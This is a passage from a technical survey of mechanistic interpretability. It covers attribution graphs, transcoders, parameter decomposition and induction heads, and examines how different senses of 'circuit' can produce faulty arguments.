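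Substituting these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by keeping only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, this level of agreement makes the replacement a poor basis for explaining the original model.

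The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The local model's activations and output then match the original's exactly, with features accounting for part of them and unexplained errors for the rest. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because adding back the errors would produce it with any transcoder.

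### How to compute and prune an attribution graph

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: active features, token embeddings, errors, and possible output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, only the features' own thresholds remain non-linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from the source's output vectors to the target's input vector, both directly along the residual stream and through the OV matrices of attention heads. If $a_s$ is 3 and $w_{s \to t}$ is 0.4, the edge is 1.2. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so the graph accounts for that input completely, although part of it may come from error nodes.

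Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then $A^2$ measures influence along paths of two edges, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

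They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and reduce the explained behaviour by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness score of 0.87, and keeping 55 gave 0.70. (Completeness here means the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from errors, weighted by the nodes' influence. This differs from the criterion Wang and colleagues gave the same name.)

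A person then groups the surviving features that play a common role into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. For instance, when the model completes an acronym for a phrase containing "Digital", three features respond to that word in different contexts. They are grouped into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method good enough to replace this manual grouping.

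### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test because the researchers can plot each feature's activation for every pair of two-digit numbers. Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph for this prompt shows several parallel routes to the answer.

1. Features at the two numbers represent their last digits, their exact values and their rough sizes.
2. One route handles the last digit. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promotes features for sums that end in 5.
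3. Other routes estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and activate features for sums near 92.
4. Together, these promote a feature for sums ending in 95, and the answer follows.

The feature for "6 plus 9" in step 2 acts like an entry in a table of sums. The model has to represent particular combinations like this first and then merge them, because a single feature can't detect every pair with a given sum. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input from the two numbers has the form $g(x) + h(y)$. For a feature meant to detect any sum equal to 5, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature fires on both of the first two, it must also fire on at least one of the other two, even though neither equals 5.

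Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. They reversed the sign of a supernode's activation and measured the effect on other supernodes. Reversing the feature for "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit route and left the rough-size route mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself. The researchers point out that this interpretation has a limit, since reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would give.

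In the 18-layer model, the same method revealed two routes for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One promotes sports in general, and the other runs from the name to basketball. Suppressing either route greatly lowered the score for "basketball" but affected the other route much less, as expected from the graph if the two work in parallel.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

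These experiments test the graphs only coarsely. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, picked the range of layers that had the largest effect, and froze the attention patterns. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers.

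Cross-layer transcoders can hide steps that the original model takes. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders for each layer show a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduces these to features in the first layer. It also misses a stage where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. Its graph is easier to read, with an average path of 2.3 edges compared with 3.7, but it may match the model less closely.

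The method fails on some prompts. When someone disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and misspellings, Haiku refused it, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. Explaining a confident false answer requires knowing why these features were inactive.

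Interpreting even a clean graph depends on labeling its features correctly. In the arithmetic study, the researchers first thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented sums ending in 5, and they corrected the mistake only because they could plot every case. Researchers cannot make such a plot for features related to refusal or deception.

### Why a head attends where it does

Frozen attention is the most serious omission. The graph records what each head moved through its OV matrix, but not why its QK matrix selected that position. In one example, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to features on the tokens that follow "(B)". It does not show how the model identified B as correct, because that information affected the answer by directing attention. The researchers later found three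 features that seem to mark a correct option and confirmed through interventions that these mattered, but had to guess at much of the remaining mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central, and report many other prompts where this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless".

An attention score can in principle be divided among features, because it is a product of two activation vectors. Suppose the destination has features with activations $f_k$ and directions $v_k$, and the source has activations $f'_l$ along directions $v_l$. Leaving out errors, constants and normalisation, the score is

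$$\sum_k \sum_l f_k\, f'_l\, \left(v_k^T W_{QK}\, v_l\right)$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, so the number of terms grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, one score in one head has 10,000 terms.

The factor in brackets depends only on the weights and the learned directions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) precomputes it for every pair of features and uses it to reconstruct attention patterns. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers. For one pair of positions, a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other, as one would hope. The paper also separates the part of a score that depends on both tokens from the part that favours a source token regardless of the destination.

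Another approach is to look for a few multidimensional features instead of thousands of single directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's queries into a part that encodes order, a part that encodes word identity, and a remainder. It then measures how much each part contributes to the attention score for each token. Some of the score remains unexplained. If the subspaces for order and identity overlap, their shares of the score depend on which subspace the researcher removes first.

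A large contribution to a score does not guarantee much attention, because softmax weighs each source's score against all the others. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore uses different measures for query-side and key-side features. A query-side feature's attention always adds up to 1, and the feature is specialised if most of that attention goes to one key feature. A key-side feature can receive attention from any number of queries, and is important if it receives the largest share from many of them. Neither measure shows whether the attention changed the model's answer.

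### Features as nodes again, with edges that vary

Attribution graphs return to the features and connections of the 2020 definition, after a period in which most circuits consisted of heads and layers. However, Olah and colleagues took their weights from the original network, while the nodes of an attribution graph exist only in the transcoder. The graph's edges also change with the prompt, because each one includes the source node's activation and may include an attention pattern.

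The choice of dictionary affects the nodes too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. The model seemed to have many features for saying "during", each for different contexts, and these became narrower as the transcoder grew. This is called feature splitting, and it casts doubt on whether a graph's nodes are units of the original model.

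One kind of connection in a transcoder is fixed, as the 2020 definition requires. The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ between features $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of $j$'s input vector with the sum of $i$'s output vectors over the layers between them. But because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs have large virtual weights by accident. Two features can have a large virtual weight even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect.

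Ameisen and colleagues filter out such connections by weighting them with the features' average activations over many texts:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is zero for two features that never fire together, even if their virtual weight is 5. Filtering connections this way made many of them easier to interpret, but it can also remove connections that explain why a feature is off. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the TWERA between them is zero.

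Weighted connections can still help predict what a feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that respond to the word "green". The first connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and suppressing it when a model had to name the colour of grass changed the answer to "Red". The second connects to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Suppressing it changed the answer to a question about those codes but had no effect on the answer about grass.

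To see whether this generalises, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked which feature in each group would affect a given prompt. They scored its rankings from 0 (always right) to 1, where random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions of the features, and adding the connections improved this to 0.355. The gain and the test were both small, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

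Longer prompts are another problem, since graphs grow with the number of tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from whole conversation turns instead of individual tokens. When a question concerned one paragraph of a model's instructions, that paragraph always received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. This shows that the graphs can find relevant text, but not that they can explain how the model used it.

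### Splitting the weights instead

All these features come from activations, and researchers still have to work out which weights produced them. Parameter decomposition starts with the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and tries to write it as a sum of simpler vectors, each meant to be a mechanism. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, some part of this sum should implement that fact, even if the weights involved are scattered over several layers. Removing that part should make no difference on inputs that don't involve the fact.

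Attribution-based parameter decomposition trains weight components to meet three conditions: they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed on any one input, and each is simple. To limit how many are needed, the method estimates from gradients how much each component matters for an input, runs the network with only the top few, and adjusts those to reproduce the original output. A component is simple if it involves few directions and few layers. Without the simplicity condition, the whole network could count as a single component.

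Braun and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they knew. One stored features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions across layers. The method recovered these mechanisms with small errors. It required too much compute for larger networks, because each component had as many parameters as the whole network.

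*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the components cheaper by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T$$

Given an input $x$, a piece outputs $U_c\,(V_c \cdot x)$. It measures how much of the direction $V_c$ is present in $x$ and outputs that amount of the direction $U_c$. Under the 2020 definition, each piece is a connection between two directions, so this method looks for a circuit's edges first. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Pieces from different matrices that are active together can later form a larger component.

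### Testing every combination of removals

Bushnaq, Braun and others then applied the approach to the whole 67-million-parameter language model described earlier. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, trains a second network to estimate how important each piece is at each token. Removing any combination of pieces with an importance of 0, wholly or partly, should not change the output.

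The last condition is stricter than the usual test of a task subgraph, which removes everything outside the circuit at once and so can miss errors that cancel each other out. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues use random ones and ones optimised to do as much damage as possible.

They split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever in use. The model needed an average of 205 pieces per token. Varying the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number hardly changed the number in use, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the transcoder. This suggests that the pieces are less prone to feature splitting than transcoder features are.

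The decomposition is far from exact. With every piece in place, the model's prediction error was 2.72, close to the original 2.71. When each piece was scaled by its estimated importance, the error rose to 2.99, about the level the original model had reached after 9% of its training. An optimiser then searched for a combination of supposedly unimportant removals that would harm the model. It did moderate damage when given 20 steps and changed the output completely when given 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts of a network, but they expect a better method to be much more robust.

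They also drew attribution graphs with the pieces as nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and the graph for this prediction has 150 pieces. On one route through the graph, pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries what seems to be gender information to "lost". Removing a single output piece on this route changes the model's top prediction to "his".

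Another graph shows why testing only one ablation can mislead. After "< u, v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. Without the adversary, pruning left 14 pieces that made the prediction on their own and seemed to explain it clearly. When the adversary partly restored some of the other pieces, the prediction failed completely. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the research on task subgraphs has the same weakness. If so, some of the circuits in that research are small because the test was too easy to pass.

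The pieces also help explain attention, because a single piece can span several heads. Most heads in this model's second layer pay some attention to the previous few tokens, and one head does so much more than the others. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both active on more than 96% of tokens. When they removed the two pieces' joint contribution, every head that had attended to recent tokens stopped doing so.

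Editing the weights by hand gave more modest results. One piece is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers changed its output direction so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers concede that they picked a task for which the model had unusually specialised pieces.

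### Decomposition in larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines the two approaches by learning activation features and weight pieces together. The method switches each piece on exactly when its feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to rather than the model's final output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through many layers.

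This made it possible to study much larger models, though only one matrix in each: an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, another in Gemma-2-2B, and an attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B. To measure interpretability, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts on which a piece was active and one intruder, and asked it to find the intruder. On the Gemma matrix, it found the intruder 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% of the time, the chance rate, for those of the adversarial method. The adversarial method may be hard to train on one matrix in the middle of a deep model because it learns from the model's final output.

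Cao and colleagues' method works at a larger scale but leaves out the strictest test, which requires that pieces be removable in any combination. They tried adding this requirement, found its effects mixed or negative, and dropped it. Their pieces are easier to interpret, but there is less evidence that the model uses them.

They also joined pieces from different matrices into a circuit for the task with Mary and John. These pieces lie within heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, and perform several of the same steps. They scored the connection from piece 1 to piece 2 by multiplying a fixed weight, $U_1 \cdot V_2$, by the average output of piece 1 when piece 2 is active. Apart from how it averages activations, this is the formula Ameisen and colleagues use for connections between transcoder features.

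The similarity arises because, as Cao and colleagues show, a transcoder is a special case of their decomposition, in which the direction that switches a piece on is also the direction it reads. Whether a mechanism is a set of features or a set of weights may therefore matter less than how researchers test it. A transcoder has to match the original model's activations on ordinary text, while the adversarial method also requires the output to be preserved when pieces are removed in ways that never occur in normal use. Researchers have met the adversarial standard only approximately in a small model, and not yet in a large one.

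## The induction mechanism under each definition

Researchers have studied induction, the continuation of a sequence that has started to repeat, under nearly every definition of a circuit, so it is convenient for comparing the definitions. For example, given the sequence "cat sat mat cat", with one token per word, a model performing induction would predict "sat" next.

Two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction:

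1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At "sat" it reads "cat" and adds a vector to the residual stream that marks "sat" as preceded by "cat".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the last "cat" forms its query from the current token. Its keys come from the marks, so the query matches the key at "sat".
3. The induction head attends to "sat", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "sat".

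Suppose the match gives "sat" an attention score of 5, and the other three positions score 0. Softmax then gives "sat" a weight of $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98. If full attention to "sat" would raise its logit by 4, the head raises it by about 3.9.

One layer of ordinary attention can't do this, because its key at "sat" would depend only on that token and its position. The score would be the same in "mat sat cat cat", where "sat" follows a different word. The induction head's keys must include information from the earlier head's output, and this dependence is called K-composition.

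### Evidence for the two-head account

Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer, attention-only model. They tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in the sequence, even though the model couldn't rely on the usual statistics of text.

The weights supported the same account. If it is right, an induction head's OV circuit should copy tokens, and the part of its QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head should match each token with itself. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for all the induction heads. The researchers had first picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong composition does not make eigenvalues positive, so the check was not circular.

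Weights are harder to read in models with MLP layers, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of that attended token (copying).

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses this definition to study in-context learning, measured as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, the drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change until the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key,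 which supplies what a previous-token head normally provides.

In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. They note that other mechanisms requiring several heads may form in the same period.

### An induction head is only part of an induction circuit

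Under the behavioural definition, an induction head is a single head that attends to the right token, regardless of how it finds that token. The induction circuit is the mechanism that makes the head attend there. Nanda's glossary separates the terms this way, according to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, but other writers use one name for both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls induction heads "a specialized circuit consisting of at least two attention heads", then describes where an induction head attends, which makes sense only for a single head.

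The same behaviour can come from a different circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one that doesn't use a previous-token head. A head in an earlier layer attends from the last "cat" to the first "cat" and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one in its query to attend to "sat". The two heads are linked by Q-composition, and a test on random tokens would not distinguish this circuit from the usual one.

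### How later experiments changed the account

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. The test used ordinary text, cut off at tokens after which induction tends to help. Feeding the induction heads unrelated text raised the prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports how much of this increase was undone when the heads received only the information that the two-head account says they need:

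| Claim tested | Recovered |
|---|---|
| The query depends only on the current token | 51% |
| The key depends only on the previous-token head's reading of the token before | 79% |
| The value depends only on the attended token | 90% |
| All three together | 35% |

The induction heads also used the last three tokens and first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. A hypothesis that included both recovered 86%. A less specific hypothesis, which left those first-layer heads and the previous-token head untouched, recovered 91%.

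Barez and colleagues say the pair of heads is sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. That may be true for repeating a random sequence, but on ordinary text the pair accounted for only about a third of the induction heads' contribution in Redwood's model.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly changed the account of what the heads match. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. It then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". Olsson and colleagues had already found a head that followed a sentence through its translations and also passed their test on random tokens.

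Induction heads also differ in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. To find the latter, the researchers patch a head's output into a new context and check whether it promotes later tokens of a copied word as well as the next one. If it does, they take the head to be carrying the entire word.

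When a token has had several successors, heads also differ in which one they attend to. Saanum (2025) found that some attend to the latest successor, some attend to the first, and some choose based on the tokens before the current one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) had already used learned features to distinguish heads that match long prefixes from heads that match short ones.

Previous-token heads can also depend on content. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carried "Aunt" to the first "Sally" responded mainly to a first name following a title. Cao and colleagues found something similar in a previous-token head from the circuit for Mary and John. When "went" attended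 to "John", weight components related to names contributed strongly, along with two components that are active on most tokens. Removing these components suppressed the attention.

There is now some causal evidence from larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm.

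The evidence for previous-token heads is weaker. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated eight or nine of them in each of three models, and accuracy on repeated sequences fell from 1–4.8% to 0–0.3%. Accuracy was already low before the ablation, and in one model ablating random heads also reduced it, from 4.8% to 1.3%.

In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens, the induction mechanism has two routes. *Induction in Both Directions* traces one route through heads that read the token to the left of the mask and the other through heads that read the token to its right. Removing either kind of head shifts the prediction towards the answer the other route supports.

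### What "the induction circuit" refers to in each sense

Under the 2020 definition, in which a circuit is made of features connected by weights, the nodes for "cat sat mat cat" would include "this token is 'cat'", "the previous token is 'cat'" and "the next token is 'sat'". The previous-token head's OV matrix gives the weight from the first feature to the second. The induction head's QK matrix gives a weight between "the previous token is 'cat'" at one position and "this token is 'cat'" at another. This weight adds to an attention score instead of activating a third feature, so the definition has to be broadened to include it. The circuit also needs a copy of these features for every token it can repeat, much as the curve circuit has a detector for each orientation.

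If "circuit" means a head's QK or OV matrix, the two heads have four circuits, which produce induction only in combination. The first head's QK circuit must favour the previous position, and its OV circuit must preserve which token was there. The second head's QK circuit must match that information with the current token, and its OV circuit must copy the attended token. Apart from any effect of position, these properties depend only on the fixed weights, so they hold even when the text never repeats.

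**A task subgraph.** In a graph that separates queries, keys and values, the simple version has these edges, leaving aside whatever sets the first head's attention:

- from the embedding to the previous-token head's value
- from the previous-token head to the induction head's key
- from the embedding to the induction head's query and to its value
- from the induction head to the logits

By Redwood's measure this subgraph would fail any demanding tolerance on ordinary text, and one that passes would include more first-layer heads.

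**A feature graph for one prompt.** The original attribution graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt had a strong edge from features on "Sally" to the output "Sally", but did not show why the model attended to that token. To find out, Kamath and colleagues split attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The important heads seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to change 3–10% of all heads, possibly because other heads compensate.

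The graph can differ even between similar prompts. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", the model used the textbook induction mechanism alongside the search for aunts' names, matching "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary".

**Learned weight components.** Here the circuit would consist of pieces of weight matrices. Cao and colleagues looked for these pieces using sequences of 60 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. A piece involved in induction should be active in the second copy but not in the first.

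If a circuit is an understandable part of a model, the two-head induction mechanism is a circuit. The induction head alone is also a circuit if "the previous token is 'cat'" counts as an interpretable input, in which case this definition doesn't distinguish the head from the full mechanism.

### The senses compared

| Sense | Nodes | Edges | Scope | Must people understand it? | Does an untrained network have one? | How researchers test a claim |
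|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-and-weight circuit | neurons or directions | weights | all inputs | no | yes, by the letter of the definition | interpret the nodes independently; edit or rewrite the weights |
| QK and OV circuits | tokens or directions that the matrix relates | matrix entries | all inputs | no | yes | existence needs no test; eigenvalues and attention patterns test what they do |
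| Task subgraph | heads, layers or neurons | outputs passed between components | a task | no | only trivially | ablate everything outside it |
| Feature circuit | learned features and errors | estimated effects | usually a task | no | yes, if someone trains a dictionary on it | ablate features inside or outside it |
| Attribution graph | learned features, tokens, errors and outputs | activation times weight | one prompt | no | yes, if someone trains a transcoder on it | change features in the original model |
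| Circuit of learned weight components | pieces of weight matrices | effects between pieces | a task or a prompt | no | yes, if someone decomposes its weights | remove unneeded pieces in many combinations |
| Understandable part | anything | anything | any | yes, at least in principle | rarely | no agreed test |

As the column on untrained networks shows, an untrained model can meet some of the definitions. It has QK and OV circuits because they are part of the architecture. It has no preference for "sat", so its average score on the task is near zero with or without its edges, and an empty subgraph would satisfy the formula for faithfulness. Dictionaries, transcoders and weight decompositions could also be fitted to it, but the resulting graphs would not describe anything it had learned.

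When an induction circuit first exists also depends on the definition. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a small model learned an artificial matching task, and its previous-token heads and induction heads appeared together as its error dropped. If a circuit is a subgraph that performs the task, it can exist only from that point, but those heads had QK and OV circuits before training began.

### Which senses can be derived from others

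A task subgraph made of heads determines a set of QK and OV matrices, namely those of its heads. These matrices and a set of feature directions together determine the weights in a feature-and-weight circuit. An attribution graph is a feature circuit for one prompt, and averaging many of these graphs gives a candidate circuit for a task. The pieces in a weight decomposition add up, at least approximately, to the original matrices.

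Most of the other derivations fail.

Matrices do not determine features. For example, an OV matrix that copies every direction equally does not distinguish the directions for "cat" and "sat" from any others. Such a matrix doesn't determine a set of weight components either, since it can be split along many axes. Researchers have to choose among the possible directions and axes using activations or some measure of simplicity.

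Nor do a few features and their weights determine a matrix. Suppose "cat" and "sat" are the two axes of a small space, and compare

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weight from "cat" to "cat" is 1 in both. The first matrix also copies "sat", but the second suppresses it.

The matrices of two heads can't establish a task subgraph on their own. Two heads can have ideal induction matrices in a model that never repeats a sequence, for instance if a later head subtracts whatever the induction head writes. That model has no sequence-repeating behaviour for a task subgraph to reproduce.

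A subgraph of heads does not show which features those heads use. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and helps measure the width of a line. If that head were a node in a subgraph for each of these three tasks, it would stand for a different computation in each.

The edge weights in an attribution graph can change from one prompt to another. In "cat sat mat cat", the edge from "sat" to the output "sat" is strong. If the last word is "dog", the induction head should no longer attend to "sat", and the edge should nearly vanish even though the model's weights are unchanged. Using more prompts only partly solves this problem. With attention frozen, graphs for a thousand repeated sequences could all omit the step in which the previous-token head marks "sat", yet ablating that head could destroy the behaviour. Averaging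 also hides differences between prompts. A feature circuit averaged over literal repetitions and rhymes would not show which kind of match the model used on any one of them.

Redwood's experiment also shows that an account can be understandable without being sufficient, and vice versa. The two-head account is easy to follow but recovered only 35% of the induction heads' contribution. The hypothesis that recovered 91% did so partly by leaving several first-layer heads to run as usual, without explaining what the induction heads used from their outputs.

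## Where the ambiguity misleads, and proposed remedies

One kind of circuit rarely determines another, so an argument that switches between senses of "circuit" can have true premises and a false conclusion. Researchers have noticed the ambiguity, but most published complaints are about related terms.

The asker of the forum question *What is a circuit?* had come across two accounts. In one, a circuit is a subgraph that implements a specific computation, and researchers find it by ablating components. In the other, it is a sequence of operations on features. The asker also wondered whether a different definition of "feature" would produce different circuits. The respondent thought different methods of finding features would probably give different results, but knew of no circuit research comparing them.

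In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of "mechanistic", ranging from research that makes causal claims about a model's internals to any interpretability research. They also list "feature" and "illusion" as overloaded terms, but not "circuit", which they define in passing as a group of components that closely replicates the full model's performance on a narrow task. They cite both Wang and colleagues and Olah and colleagues for this definition, although the curve circuit that Olah and colleagues describe doesn't have to replicate the model's performance on any task.

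Saphra and Wiegreffe also disagree with Nanda about induction heads, a standard example. Nanda counts them as an end-to-end circuit. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider them one component of the path from input to output, and say a complete account would also explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. The two sides may agree on every fact about the model and disagree only about what a circuit must include to count as "end-to-end".

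The ambiguity of "feature" has drawn more attention than that of "circuit". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports an argument by Williams that "feature" can mean either what a representation is about (its content) or the thing inside the model that carries that content (its vehicle). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use the word for neurons, directions, dictionary elements and the nodes of feature circuits. It attributes this variety to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis, which shared definitions would not resolve.

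### From having a QK circuit to being understood

Consider this argument:

1. Every attention head has a QK circuit.
2. A circuit is a part of a model that performs an understandable computation.
3. Therefore, researchers understand every attention head.

The first premise is true if "circuit" means a matrix, and the second is true if it means an understandable part. The QK matrix of an untrained head satisfies the first premise but computes nothing worth understanding, so no single meaning makes both premises true. The conclusion also replaces "understandable" with "understood". GPT-2 small has 144 QK circuits, one per head, and Wang and colleagues gave roles to only 26 of those heads, on one task.

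None of the works discussed here makes this error in full, but its premises can easily appear together. The LessWrong post *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* introduces the framework that the QK circuit comes from, and defines a circuit as a subset of a transformer's operations that people can understand in isolation. *Legible-by-Construction* comes closer to the conclusion by calling the QK circuit already legible, but it applies the term to the attention pattern.

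### From circuits in general to one subgraph

The next argument concerns the circuit for sentences about Mary and John:

1. Circuits recur across models.
2. These 26 heads in GPT-2 small are a circuit.
3. Therefore, the same circuit will appear in other models.

The first premise comes from the universality claim in *Zoom In*, which concerns analogous features and the weights between them. In the second premise, "circuit" means a subgraph that passed a test on a set of prompts. It is also unclear whether the first premise means that all circuits recur or only some, and the conclusion follows only if all of them do.

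The evidence doesn't show that all language models learn similar circuits. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls the evidence mixed, because researchers have found similar circuits in several language models but also models that may have learned different circuits when trained from different initial weights. Nanda thinks a bolder version of universality, in which a limited family of important circuits reflects deep principles of how networks learn, is probably false.

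*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) could lead readers to confuse the senses of "circuit", even though its argument doesn't equivocate between them. It defines a circuit as a subgraph, running from the inputs to the model's final projection, that is sufficient for a behaviour, and credits this definition partly to Olah and colleagues. It then reports that similar circuits recur across models, but cites separate studies for this, so the claim doesn't depend on the definition. A reader could still wrongly conclude that the 2020 universality claim was about sufficient subgraphs.

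The conclusion is partly true for these 26 heads. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced the circuit again in GPT-2 medium and found all the same kinds of component. But one kind had a different effect, which nobody could have inferred from the word "circuit". The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, while the one active negative name mover in GPT-2 medium lowers the score of the repeated name, which helps the model. That head was also the most important one for the task in GPT-2 medium.

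### From one prompt to a task

Attribution graphs invite a different mistake:

1. This graph explains why the model continued the Colosseum prompt with "Rome".
2. The prompt is an example of recalling where a landmark is.
3. Therefore, the model uses this mechanism to recall where landmarks are.

Here the scope changes. The graph is a circuit for one prompt, and the conclusion treats it as a circuit for a task.

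*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured how much such circuits vary. For six tasks and five models, the researchers computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, keeping the 10% of nodes with the largest estimated effects. They then calculated the share of each prompt's circuit made up of nodes that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. The median share was 88.6% when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features were only slightly more consistent than circuits of neurons.

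These figures make it risky to generalise from one fine-grained graph, but they don't show that the model uses a new mechanism for every prompt. Two prompts can activate different neurons that do the same job, just as two copying circuits can have different edges yet each work on the other's prompts.

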